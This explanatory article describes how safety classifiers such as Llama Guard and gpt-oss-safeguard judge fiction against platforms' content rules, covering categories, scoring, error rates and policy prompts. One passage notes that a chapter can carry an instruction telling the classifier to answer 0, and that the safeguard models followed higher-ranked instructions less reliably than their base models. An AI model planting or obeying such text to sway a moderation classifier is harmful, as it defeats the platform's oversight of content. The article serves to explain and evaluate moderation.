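# Policy-reasoning classifiers and the content rules of fiction platforms

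## Fiction platforms, their content rules and the classifiers that apply them

A fiction platform is an online service where people publish stories, or write and play them with an AI, under the service's content rules. The larger platforms receive far more text than their staff can read, so many of them leave part of the checking to a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories such as "allowed" and "not allowed". For a long time, classifiers learned their categories in training, and a platform that wanted different categories had to retrain its classifier. A newer kind of classifier takes the platform's written rules as part of its input, writes out its reasoning about whether a text breaks them, and then gives a verdict. The best-known open example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025.

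Fiction is harder for both old and new classifiers to judge. A murder scene in a crime novel can share most of its words with a real murder threat, and one platform may allow a chapter that another prohibits.

### Hosts and AI writing services

Some platforms host stories written by people. Wattpad, where writers post novels chapter by chapter, had about 75.7 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a non-profit archive of fan fiction, which is stories by fans about existing characters or celebrities. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, says AO3 holds over 16.7 million works. Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) is Amazon's self-publishing service, and the bookseller Kobo competes with it.

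On other platforms, an AI writes with the user. In Latitude's AI Dungeon, the player types what a character does and a language model continues the story. JanitorAI offers conversations with fictional characters that other users designed.

Platforms that host fiction judge texts that already exist, and they differ in how much of this work they automate. AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* says that volunteers look only at works someone has reported, and that "humans, not algorithms or bots" review the reports. Wattpad uses automated tools to find violations and human reviewers to handle appeals. Amazon describes a mix of machine learning, other automation and human teams.

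AI services face a further problem because half of the text does not exist until the moment of play. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* describes Latitude's solution. The system generates several possible continuations for each move, so if one fails the filter, the player can receive another. The filter is narrow and chiefly covers content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude does not otherwise moderate unpublished single-player stories, and it does not penalize players whose stories trigger the filter. Other rules apply once a user publishes something.

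### Four jobs that content rules do

Platforms use their rules to forbid some works, to rate others by age, to require warnings, and to restrict where a work appears. In its *Content Policy*, in force since November 2024, AO3 promises not to remove anything "for offensiveness" unless it breaks some other rule. Most of AO3's prohibitions concern what people do with texts, such as plagiarising, advertising, harassing someone or publishing a stranger's address. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, by contrast, list kinds of content that the company refuses to sell, including hate speech, pornography and "other material we deem inappropriate or offensive". Yet Amazon's *Content Guidelines for Books* put the same list after a defence of access to the written word, "including content that may be considered objectionable". An author or a classifier with only those two phrases to go on would have to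 guess which objectionable content Amazon would refuse as offensive.

In 2024, Wattpad raised the age of consent in its stories to 18. According to Wattpad's *Upgrading our moderation capabilities*, characters under 18 may kiss and hold hands. A story may not depict a sexual act between two of them, but it may allude to one as long as the act is "NOT described in any way". This permission is an exception rule, a rule that permits, in stated circumstances, what another rule forbids.

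Exceptions to content rules can be very specific. JanitorAI's *Violence* guideline, last edited in June 2026, prohibits detailed descriptions of child abuse but lets an adult character mention past abuse briefly and in general terms. It also prohibits sexual content involving corpses but exempts undead characters who show "clear intellectual capacity, agency, and the ability to communicate consent". A general-purpose list of harms is unlikely to include an exemption for undead characters.

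Age ratings place fiction on a scale instead of simply allowing or banning it. Before a user of AI Dungeon can publish a scenario, the opening situation from which other people will play, an AI reads it and rates it Everyone, Teen, Mature or Unrated. A creator who disagrees with the rating can ask for a human review. AI Dungeon's *Community Guidelines* make the creator responsible for setting an appropriate rating and strongly encourage accepting the AI's suggestion. For the text that the AI writes during play, AI Dungeon introduced a separate setting with three levels, Safe, Moderate and Mature, which it likens to the American film ratings PG, PG-13 and R. Amazon KDP uses narrower age bands for young readers, from picture books for ages 0 to 2 up to teen novels for ages 13 to 17, though the reading-age field is optional, according to its *Primary Audience and Reading Age*.

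The line between two ratings can depend on literary judgement. Latitude's *Community Guidelines* for Voyage, another of the company's story platforms, reserve the Mature rating for worlds that explore "dark themes with purpose, serious consequences, and significant moral ambiguity". A classifier that only detects violence or sex cannot determine whether a dark theme has a purpose. Latitude also classes explicit sexual content as "Unpublishable" on Voyage but has an Unrated level for it on AI Dungeon, so the same passage needs a different verdict on each platform.

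Platforms differ in how firmly they ask authors for content warnings. JanitorAI requires tags and warnings on anything that "includes or centers on" torture, abuse, crime and several other themes. Pocket Gems tells authors on Episode, its interactive story service, that they "should" put a warning on a scene that might act as a trigger (*What is or is not acceptable on the Episode Platform*). Wattpad only tells authors that "you can include" one (*How to write a content warning*).

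AO3 has the most elaborate system. Creators must fill in a rating and a warning field, but AO3 always accepts "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings" as a sufficient entry for the second. Readers who open such a work must be prepared for any content. A graphic killing may therefore break a tagging rule if the creator has labelled the work as free of graphic violence, but not if the creator has opted out of warnings. A moderator or a classifier needs both the label and the story to check compliance. AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) lists incorrect ratings and warnings among the violations that its volunteers handle.

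A platform can also change the meaning of a label after creators have applied it. When AO3 revised its terms in 2024, it announced that every work with the warning "Underage" would automatically display "Underage Sex" instead, and that creators who disliked the new label could switch to the opt-out.

Platforms also decide where a work appears and who can see it. A Wattpad moderator who reviews a reported story can leave it visible, mark it as mature or remove it. Wattpad keeps flagged stories out of search results and rankings during review. In a notice from before 2023, Wattpad described limiting Mature stories to users who had registered as 17 or older, and blocking a wider range of tags and search terms. On KDP, a children's book without a suitable reading age may lose its place in the children's categories and will not appear in age-specific searches. AO3 leaves most of these decisions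 to readers. It requires adult works to be rated Mature, Explicit or Not Rated, and offers filters that let readers exclude tags.

A platform that wants to automate all of this must determine whether to remove each chapter, what rating to give it, and which warnings are missing. Sometimes it also needs to know the age of the person who wants to read the chapter, which it can't learn from the text.

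### Depicting a thing and promoting it

On AO3, an author may post a novel in which a man rapes the heroine and most of the book follows her recovery, provided it carries a suitable rating and warning or uses the opt-outs. JanitorAI allows sexual abuse as a theme in strictly fictional scenarios that carry the right tags and do not "promote, endorse, or encourage" it in real life. KDP refuses a book that "glorifies rape", which this one presumably does not. The author could have trouble at Kobo, whose *Content Policy* prohibits adult content that depicts illegal or exploitative acts and extends this to material with "direct or indirect references" to a list of subjects that includes sexual violence. Read literally, that covers the novel whatever its attitude to the crime. A moderator could also reasonably read the clause more narrowly, because it comes under a heading about sexual exploitation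 and after a sentence about explicit content.

Much of the disagreement between these platforms is over whether to ban depicting something or to ban glorifying, promoting or endorsing it. A moderator can enforce a ban on depiction by looking for the thing on the page, but the second kind of rule, which is very common, requires them to decide what attitude the work takes. KDP refuses what "advocates terrorism". JanitorAI permits torture in a story if it is not "fetishized, glamorized, or presented as desirable". Even AO3, which tolerates nearly any fictional subject, prohibits content that "advocates specific, real, harmful actions towards real people".

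AO3's version is easier to apply than the others because it requires a real target and a specific action, and a story about invented people has neither. A platform can also narrow the question by describing how the forbidden attitude would appear in a scene. On Episode, Pocket Gems bars any portrayal of suicide or self-harm "as feeling good, being a relief, or a means of escape", and separately bars graphic description of either. Two moderators who disagree about whether a story glorifies suicide might still agree about whether a scene presents it as a relief.

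Some rules depend on facts outside the text. JanitorAI forbids stories modelled on real crimes, so whoever applies the rule must recognise the case. AO3 holds that writing fiction about a real person is never harassment in itself, even when the person dies in the plot. It may become harassment if the author posts it so that the subject will see it, for instance by dedicating it to them as a gift through the site. A classifier that receives only the story cannot apply this rule, because the rule depends on how the story was posted.

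### Fixed classifiers and classifiers that read a policy

To people who build classifiers, a policy is the written rules, definitions and examples that a moderator or program uses to judge a text. A taxonomy is a classifier's list of harm categories, such as violence, sexual content and self-harm, with their definitions. A platform's public rule page is rarely a complete policy in this sense. Amazon's page uses "glorifies" without a definition or an example, and human moderators can rely on training and habit to interpret it.

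Traditionally, a developer collects thousands of texts, people label each as safe or unsafe under some policy, and the developer trains the classifier to match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", so it has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The term fixed classifier covers these models and, more broadly, any model trained to sort text into harm categories set before release, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma.

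A policy-reading classifier takes both a policy and a text as input and judges the text against the policy. A policy-reasoning classifier also does this, but writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A moderator can read this reasoning, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, to see which rule the classifier applied and why.

If Wattpad had trained a fixed classifier before it raised its age limit for characters to 18 in 2024, the training examples would have included many scenes labeled as permitted between characters above the old limit but under 18. The classifier would have kept allowing such scenes after the rule changed. To correct it, Wattpad would have had to relabel those examples, find more of them and retrain the classifier. With a policy-reading classifier, a moderator could change the age in one sentence of the policy, but would need to test whether the classifier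 followed the new sentence.

The newer classifiers are built on language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a chapter of 3,000 English words is roughly 4,000 tokens. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task, such as moderation. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and a model has open weights if its developer publishes them for download. A platform can run an open-weights classifier on its own machines, without sending its users' unpublished stories to another company.

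The oldest automatic method is the keyword list, which some sites still use to block certain tags or search terms. Keyword lists are cheap to run and predictable, but they cannot distinguish a slur that a villain shouts from one that a reader posts under the chapter. Trained moderation models improved on them by learning from labelled examples. OpenAI offers some of these models through its Moderation API, which other companies' software can call, and published a paper and test set on the method in 2022. In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to sort conversations into a list of harm categories. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight counterpart to an internal tool, which applies a policy that each user supplies. The older methods remain in use, partly because reasoning takes time and computing power, and partly because OpenAI found that a classifier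 trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Counting a classifier's mistakes

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a permitted text that it flags, and a false negative is a forbidden text that it passes. Three measures summarise how often this happens. Precision is the share of flags that are right. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches. F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either figure is low:

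F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 chapters, 100 of which break a rule. Its classifier catches 90 of those 100, a recall of 90%, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 chapters. The moderators therefore receive 585 flags, of which only 90 are correct. Precision is about 15%, and F1 is about 0.26.

Precision is this low mainly because violations are rare. If 500 of the 10,000 chapters broke the rule, the same classifier would raise 450 correct flags and 475 false ones, for a precision of about 49%. With 100 violations, the developers could reach almost the same precision by cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 1%. Published test sets often contain a much larger share of violations than a real platform does, so a classifier's precision in a test can be much higher than in ordinary use.

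Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would hide the problem. It is about 95% in the original example, but a program that flagged nothing would score 99%.

The harm from the 495 false positives depends on what the platform does with flagged chapters. If it removes them all automatically, 495 writers lose work that broke no rule. If moderators review them first, they have 585 chapters to read instead of 10,000, although the 10 missed violations stay up until a reader complains. If 1% of the works on an archive the size of AO3 broke some rule, a classifier with these error rates would wrongly flag more than 800,000 works, too many for a team of volunteers to review.

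One remedy is to use a prefilter, a fast classifier that uses little compute, to select texts for a slower and more thorough one. If the second classifier had the same error rates as the first and the two made their mistakes independently, it would flag 81 violations and about 25 permitted chapters among the 585 it received. Precision would rise from 15% to about 77%, but recall would fall from 90% to 81%, because the second classifier would not receive the violations the first missed and would miss some itself. The assumption of independence is generous, though. If the first classifier wrongly flags a battle scene, the second may well do so for the same reason, and it would then remove fewer of the false flags.

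## How fixed classifiers such as Llama Guard judge a passage of fiction

Meta built Llama Guard to check conversations with chatbots, not to moderate fiction platforms. A developer can run it on what the user typed, what the chatbot answered, or both, and can block whatever it labels unsafe.

### From a passage to a score

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) described the first version in *Llama Guard*. It was a fine-tuned copy of Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. They took opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected and generated new answers with one of Meta's models. Meta's red team, which usually attacks models to find faults, then labelled the messages and answers under six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters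 of them for training. Only 283 of the user messages fell under sexual content and 89 under self-harm, two subjects that matter a good deal in fiction, compared with 3,915 under criminal planning.

Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, is the version that Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls the latest. It has 12 billion weights, accepts images as well as text, and uses 14 categories, coded S1 to S14. Thirteen come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium:

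- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation (S1 to S4)
- defamation, specialised advice, privacy and intellectual property (S5 to S8)
- indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content and elections (S9 to S13)

Meta added S14, which covers attempts to abuse the tools with which a chatbot runs program code.

To have a passage judged, the platform's software builds a prompt with four parts. The first states the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's for unsafe content. The list of categories comes next, followed by the conversation and the required answer format.

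An AI story service can easily fill in this template by entering the player's move as the user's message and the continuation as the chatbot's answer. A chapter written for Wattpad is neither a user's message nor a chatbot's answer. Google's researchers had a similar problem when they tested their own classifier on a set of passages from web pages, and they entered each passage as a chatbot's answer to an empty message (*ShieldGemma*, 2024). A platform could do the same with chapters, but it would need to test how well this works, because Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to classify users' messages and chatbots' answers as two separate tasks.

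Llama Guard generates its answer one token at a time. The first line is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line gives the codes of the violated categories, for instance "S1,S2". In the first version each of the two verdicts is a single token, so the first token settles the matter. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token it could produce, and the developer can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score:

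score = P(first token is "unsafe", given the prompt)

The platform then picks a threshold and flags every passage that scores at or above it. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes the same procedure for the previous version. A platform with a threshold of 0.5 would flag a stabbing scene that scores 0.62, but one with a threshold of 0.8 would not. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but also catches fewer violations.

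Llama Guard gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. When it flags a chapter, the moderator gets a category code but isn't told which sentence was responsible. Long chapters are also difficult for it, because Inan and colleagues trained the first version on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens. A 3,000-word chapter would take up nearly all of that before the software added the list of categories.

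### What the categories cover in a story

Most of Llama Guard 4's crime categories cover promoting a crime but not depicting one. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* defines S1 as covering responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" violent crimes, which a stabbing in a thriller normally doesn't do. Two other categories do cover depiction. S4 includes any text that describes the sexual abuse of children, and S12 covers anything that contains erotica.

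The descriptions that Meta supplies for the prompt are worded a little differently, which matters for novels. In them, S1 covers content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" violent crime. A murderer who narrates his own story and justifies himself is excusing his crimes, even if the author plainly condemns him. Meta also offers a shorter list of category names without descriptions. With that list, the model receives only the words "Violent Crimes" and has to rely on its training to determine what they cover.

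The table sets four categories beside platform rules on similar subjects.

| Llama Guard 4 category | A platform's rule | A story on which they differ |
|---|---|---|
| S3: text that enables, encourages or endorses sex crimes | Kobo bars adult content with direct or indirect references to sexual violence | A novel about a rape survivor's recovery falls outside S3 but breaks Kobo's rule, read literally |
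| S11: text that enables, encourages or endorses self-harm | Episode bars graphic descriptions of self-harm | A graphic scene that makes self-harm look horrifying falls outside S11 but breaks Episode's rule |
| S12: text that contains erotica | AI Dungeon has an Unrated level for explicit sexual content | An explicit love scene between adults falls under S12, but AI Dungeon has a place for it |
| S5: false claims likely to injure a living person's reputation | AO3 does not treat fiction about a real person as harassment in itself | A story in which a real singer commits a murder may fall under S5 but is not harassment on AO3 |

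Some categories make little sense for fiction. S6 covers specialised medical advice, which a doctor in a hospital drama gives routinely. A political thriller would violate S13, which covers false information about elections, if a corrupt official in it announced the wrong polling day. S8 covers text that may violate somebody's intellectual property rights, and a classifier could apply that to nearly everything on an archive of fan fiction, where every author borrows characters.

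Llama Guard also has no category that covers JanitorAI's exemption for undead characters who can consent, AO3's requirement that a story's warnings fit its contents, or Wattpad's exception for romance between characters under 18. The categories nearest to Wattpad's exception are S4 (abuse) and S12 (erotica).

Llama Guard also does not give age ratings. It sorts text into safe and unsafe, while AI Dungeon needs to distinguish Everyone from Teen and Teen from Mature. Llama Guard's score is a poor substitute for a rating because it measures the model's confidence that a passage is unsafe, not the severity of the content. A short, unmistakable piece of mild erotica could score higher than a far more brutal scene that the model classifies with less confidence. Some other fixed classifiers do grade severity. When Inan and colleagues compared Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety with Llama Guard,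 it returned a number from 0 to 6 for each of four categories. A platform could try to match such a scale to its ratings, but the scale would not help with a rule like Voyage's, which depends on whether a story explores its dark themes "with purpose".

### How far a platform can change the rules

Llama Guard receives its list of categories with each passage, so OpenAI's remark that a traditional classifier never sees the safety policy does not hold for it. Meta says that developers can customise the list. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a policy-reading classifier, also describes Llama Guard 4 as adjustable through its prompt, but does not include it among the few models it names as designed to take a policy as input.

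The simplest change to Llama Guard's category list is to delete categories, and Inan and colleagues trained the first version to handle this. In some training examples, they removed categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". For example, a request for help with a burglary was labelled safe when the list mentioned only drugs and self-harm. They also shuffled the numbering so that the model could not memorise which number went with which harm. A fan-fiction archive could delete the intellectual property and elections categories, after testing that Llama Guard 4 ignores missing categories as reliably as the first version was trained to.

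A platform can also rewrite the categories or add examples. Inan and colleagues tried both on 1,680 texts that OpenAI had labelled under its own taxonomy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Classifier and policy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own categories | 0.837 |
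| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, briefly described | 0.847 |
| The same, with two to four examples per category | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0.856 |

With examples in its prompt, Llama Guard beat OpenAI's classifier on OpenAI's own test. This is weak evidence that the model follows whatever rule a platform writes, because it scored 0.837 with the wrong policy and the right one added only 0.010. The two policies' categories overlap, and the measure counts a flag as correct even if the model picks the wrong category. When Inan and colleagues scored the categories separately, the results were lower, partly because Llama Guard's training had not distinguished hate from hate that calls for violence. The experiment also did not test the exception rules that fiction platforms write, such as JanitorAI's rule allowing torture that a story does not glamorise.

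The examples were more useful than the descriptions. Inan and colleagues included safe texts that looked unsafe, and a fiction platform could do the same with a duel or a fictional threat. But two 300-word scenes for each of six categories would take about 4,800 tokens, more than the sequence length used to train the first version of Llama Guard.

A platform can change the threshold without writing new text. It can also set a separate threshold for each category by running the model once per category, with only that category in the prompt. It could then be strict about child exploitation and lenient about violent crime, though the full list would take 14 runs per passage. But changing a threshold doesn't change how the model ranks texts. If Llama Guard gives a harmless battle scene a higher score than a real threat, every threshold that catches the threat will also flag the battle scene.

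Fine-tuning is the most thorough way to adapt Llama Guard to new rules. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned it on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot labeled for toxicity. With 20% of the training data, it did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it. A platform with a record of its moderators' decisions could teach Llama Guard its own rules in the same way, but would have to retrain it whenever those rules changed.

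### Other designs

ShieldGemma, which Google offers with 2, 9 or 27 billion weights, judges one kind of harm at a time. Its prompt contains a definition of that harm and asks whether the text violates it. Google turns the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token into a score:

score = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

In its tests Google set T to 1 and α to 0, so the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.6, the score is 0.33. A larger α moves every score towards 0.5. The prompt also includes an instruction to reason step by step, but only after answering, so the reasoning cannot affect the score.

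Chakrabarti and colleagues list ShieldGemma among the classifiers with predefined policies, but this is slightly too strict because its definitions can be replaced. Google substituted OpenAI's definitions for the same OpenAI test set, and the 9-billion-weight model scored 0.907. ShieldGemma's standard definition of violence would still be awkward for novelists, because it includes acts that cause extreme injury or death "without historical or educational context" and does not mention literary context. Google's test data had only 70 examples of violence, and *ShieldGemma* reports no separate result for that category.

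WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, allows less adjustment. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained to take a user's message and a chatbot's response and label whether the message is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. An AI story service might use the refusal label to detect when its storytelling model has broken off a scene. However, WildGuard does not name a category of harm, so a platform that allows erotica but bans bomb-making instructions cannot tell which one was flagged. Its roughly 87,000 training items do include harmless messages that resemble harmful ones, such as figurative language and questions about fictional characters' private lives.

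OpenAI's Moderation API is the purest fixed classifier of the group, since the customer sends a text but no policy. The current model is based on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, and returns a score for each of 13 categories. The violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which includes most war novels and many fairy tales. In a sample result in OpenAI's documentation, a frame from a war film has a violence score above 0.8. That score is correct under OpenAI's definition, but a platform for war stories could not use it to decide what to remove. The separate category for graphic violence is more useful, because the two scores together form a crude scale that a platform might use to suggest a rating.

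Accuracy varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.875 for violence and 0.637 for threatening harassment.

### HaloGuard and its written constitution

A newer classifier, HaloGuard, has an explicit rule in favour of fiction. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), its developers at Astroware AI started from a written "constitution" that sets out what is harmful and which neighbouring uses are legitimate. They generated about 1.26 million training records from its 2,940 subcategories. The constitution includes writing fictional violence, thrillers and historical battle scenes among its harmless requests, and lists fiction, poetry and screenplays among ordinary uses.

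For each harmful subcategory, the developers also created harmless requests on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary, so that the model would not treat a word such as "accelerant" as proof of bad intent. A request about choosing a flammable liquid for arson might have a counterpart about how investigators detect one. These counterparts covered nine legitimate purposes, including history, journalism and law, but not fiction. The developers also told the generating model to reject harmful requests that were only disguised as fiction, and they put role-play frames around both harmful and harmless requests so that the frame would not influence the verdict.

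HaloGuard is a middle case because people can read its rules, but the classifier learned them in training and does not receive them with each text. A story service for young children could not forbid battle scenes by deleting the line that allows them. It would have to generate new examples and retrain the model, or add a separate filter.

HaloGuard also judges only users' requests. It can approve a request for a battle scene but was not built to assess the resulting scene or a finished chapter. An insult that asks for nothing scores near zero, so abusive comments under a story would mostly get through. On seven English tests, the smaller version, with 0.8 billion weights, wrongly flagged an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts. In a separate multilingual test, it wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in a group of Indian and Nepali languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. Error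 rates this high would be a serious problem for a platform with writers in India or Indonesia.

### Speed, stable scores and the value of labelled examples

Despite these mismatches, fixed classifiers are fast and cheap. Llama Guard has to generate only a few tokens, and Meta's sample code stops it after ten. Chakrabarti and colleagues put the limit for real-time filtering at about 100 milliseconds. Speed is especially valuable to a service like AI Dungeon, which may have to check several continuations while the player waits. Llama Guard also runs on a single graphics processor, and OpenAI's Moderation API is free. By comparison, Chakrabarti and colleagues noted in 2025 that a call to a frontier model often cost several cents.

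A passage also gets practically the same score each time if the weights and prompt stay the same, because the model does not write out a chain of reasoning that could vary between runs. A platform can therefore tune a threshold on last month's chapters and use it on this month's. The scores can change when the model does. OpenAI warns customers that they may have to recalibrate their thresholds when it upgrades the Moderation API, and Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which equally accurate classifiers disagreed about individual texts because of small differences in training, such as the random seed.

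A fixed classifier can be very accurate on the policy behind its training labels. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's own test of user messages, compared with 0.764 for the Moderation API. On OpenAI's test, the API scored slightly higher until Llama Guard received examples. A platform with thousands of consistent decisions by its own moderators could gain the same advantage on its own policy by training a classifier on them.

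A platform without such a record has to start from figures like those Meta published for Llama Guard 4. Averaged over 13 categories, the classifier caught 69% of violations in English chatbot answers and wrongly flagged 11% of permitted answers. It could do better or worse on fiction. If those rates held for 10,000 chapters of which 100 broke a rule, moderators would receive 69 correct flags and 1,089 false ones, a precision of about 6%.

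## How gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy and reaches a verdict

OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard from Safety Reasoner, a classifier it had built to check the output of its own products. Unlike Llama Guard, both models generate reasoning before they output a verdict.

### Training by agreement with experts

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement fine-tuning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Safety Reasoner's task was to label texts under a policy, and OpenAI rewarded it for matching the correct judgements of human experts.

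Suppose experts have ruled that a policy permits a torture scene. The model makes several attempts, each with reasoning and a verdict, and is rewarded for those that end in "permitted". Over many texts, it becomes more likely to produce reasoning that leads to the experts' verdict. Unlike a traditional classifier, Safety Reasoner receives the policy along with each text, so it can learn how the wording of a rule leads to a verdict. OpenAI says this reasoning also helps its models apply newly written policies.

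According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), the company made the two open models by further training its general-purpose gpt-oss models to label content by reasoning from a policy.

Several OpenAI products now use Safety Reasoner. It checks generated images and Sora 2 videos step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. For biology and self-harm, it reviews only content that smaller classifiers have flagged. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A fiction platform could introduce a new story feature in the same way.

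### Declining to write and judging what was written

OpenAI also trains the models that answer users to learn its safety policies and reason about them when they answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Safety Reasoner grew out of the same idea, that a model can reason from a written rule. But gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever rules it is given in its prompt, and it produces a label instead of an answer.

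The difference matters to an AI story service, which may use both kinds of model. Say a player types that his character tortures a captured spy. The storytelling model might decline to continue, or it might write a milder scene. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how the company, starting with GPT-5 in August 2025, trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, rather than mainly to comply or refuse. Such a model might write the interrogation but leave out any detail that would work as a real method.

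gpt-oss-safeguard has no part in any of this. It receives the scene after the storytelling model has written it, and returns a label. The service's own software then shows the scene, hides it or sends it to a moderator.

A service that confuses the storytelling model with the classifier will try to fix the wrong one. If players complain that the story keeps breaking off, a more permissive classifier policy won't help when the storytelling model is refusing to write. If the storytelling model writes freely but scenes disappear before the player sees them, the likely cause is the classifier or its policy. Wattpad's novelists write their own chapters, so a classifier there can only judge text that people have written.

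OpenAI advises against using gpt-oss-safeguard as the model that users talk to, and recommends the original gpt-oss models for that.

### One scene, from policy to verdict

JanitorAI allows torture in a story as long as the story does not present it as desirable. An invented platform might turn that into two numbered rules:

- **T1.** A scene violates this policy if it presents torture as desirable.
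- **T2.** A scene does not violate this policy merely because a character enjoys or praises torture.

One of its writers submits this:

> The captain laughed while the prisoner screamed. "Best music on the ship," he said. Behind the door, Mara bit her sleeve so nobody would hear her cry.

The platform's software sends the classifier two messages. The system message, which in a chatbot holds the developer's instructions, contains the policy and describes the answer the platform wants. The user message contains the scene. With Llama Guard, a platform has to present a chapter as part of a conversation, but OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) treats the user message as the content to classify. A chapter may itself contain instructions, such as a line telling the classifier to answer 0. In OpenAI's chat tests, the safeguard models followed higher-ranked instructions less well than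 their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons.

The messages must be in Harmony, the prompt format OpenAI trained the model on. OpenAI warns that the model does not work correctly without it. Common serving programs such as vLLM convert the messages automatically.

The model then responds in two parts, which OpenAI calls channels. The reasoning channel comes first. For the captain's scene, an invented trace might read: "The captain enjoys the torture. T2 allows that. T1 depends on how the scene presents it. Mara is in distress, and nothing invites the reader to share the captain's pleasure. T1 does not apply." The output channel then gives the verdict in the format the policy specifies, here a 0 for "no violation".

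If p is the policy, x the scene, r the reasoning trace and y the verdict, the probability of a particular trace and verdict is:

P(r, y | p, x) = P(r | p, x) × P(y | p, x, r)

The model generates a trace from the policy and the scene, then a verdict from all three. Llama Guard computes P(y | p, x) directly, without the trace r. The trace delays the verdict because the model must generate all of its tokens first. The trace can also differ between runs on the same scene, because serving programs often choose each token partly at random, in proportion to its probability. If a second trace gave less weight to Mara, the verdict might be 1.

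### Low, medium and high effort

A developer can control how long the model reasons by setting its effort to low, medium or high in the system message, for example with the line "Reasoning: high". The default is medium. OpenAI recommends low effort for straightforward cases where speed matters. According to its guide, higher effort lets the model work through several sections of a policy and handle rules that interact.

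Some evidence for this advice comes from a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of how well models apply policies supplied in the prompt, compared the model at low and very high reasoning effort. The extra reasoning made little difference when the model could apply each rule independently of the others. It raised one of the benchmark's scores by 5.5 points on policies whose rules depended on one another, and by 14.5 points on policies with unfamiliar frameworks.

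T1 and T2 depend on each other, as do Wattpad's ban on sexual scenes between minors and its exception for brief allusions. A rule against publishing a stranger's address is largely independent of other rules, and a platform could probably check it with little effort.

OpenAI has published results for gpt-oss-safeguard at all three effort settings on a multiple-choice knowledge test in 14 languages. The larger model averaged 78.1% at low effort, 79.9% at medium and 80.9% at high. Its base model gained much more from the same change, rising from 74.1% to 81.3%. These figures don't show how effort affects moderation, but they are a reason for a platform to measure the benefit on its own chapters before paying for high effort everywhere.

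OpenAI also recommends setting a high output limit or, ideally, none. A platform that kept the ten-token limit from Meta's sample code for Llama Guard would cut the model off in the first line of its reasoning and never receive a verdict. OpenAI suggests lowering the model's reasoning effort to save time, rather than limiting its output.

### Three forms of output

The policy also determines what appears in the output channel, and OpenAI's guide describes three forms. A binary output is a single character, 0 or 1. A rule label adds the identifier of the violated rule, so a platform can count violations by rule or send different kinds to different moderators. The fullest form adds a rationale of one or two sentences or a few bullet points.

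The two longer forms use JSON, a plain-text format that software can read easily. Here is an illustration, written for the captain's scene with the fields from OpenAI's guide:

```json
{
  "violation": 0,
  "policy_category": null,
  "rule_ids": ["T1", "T2"],
  "confidence": "high",
  "rationale": "The captain enjoys the torture, which T2 allows. Mara's distress keeps the scene from presenting it as desirable, so T1 does not apply."
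}
```

OpenAI's guide recommends binary output when speed matters most. It also claims, without giving measurements, that the model reasons more carefully when it has to supply a rationale. The reasoning channel comes before the output in all three forms, so a moderator can still read the reasoning when the output is only a 0.

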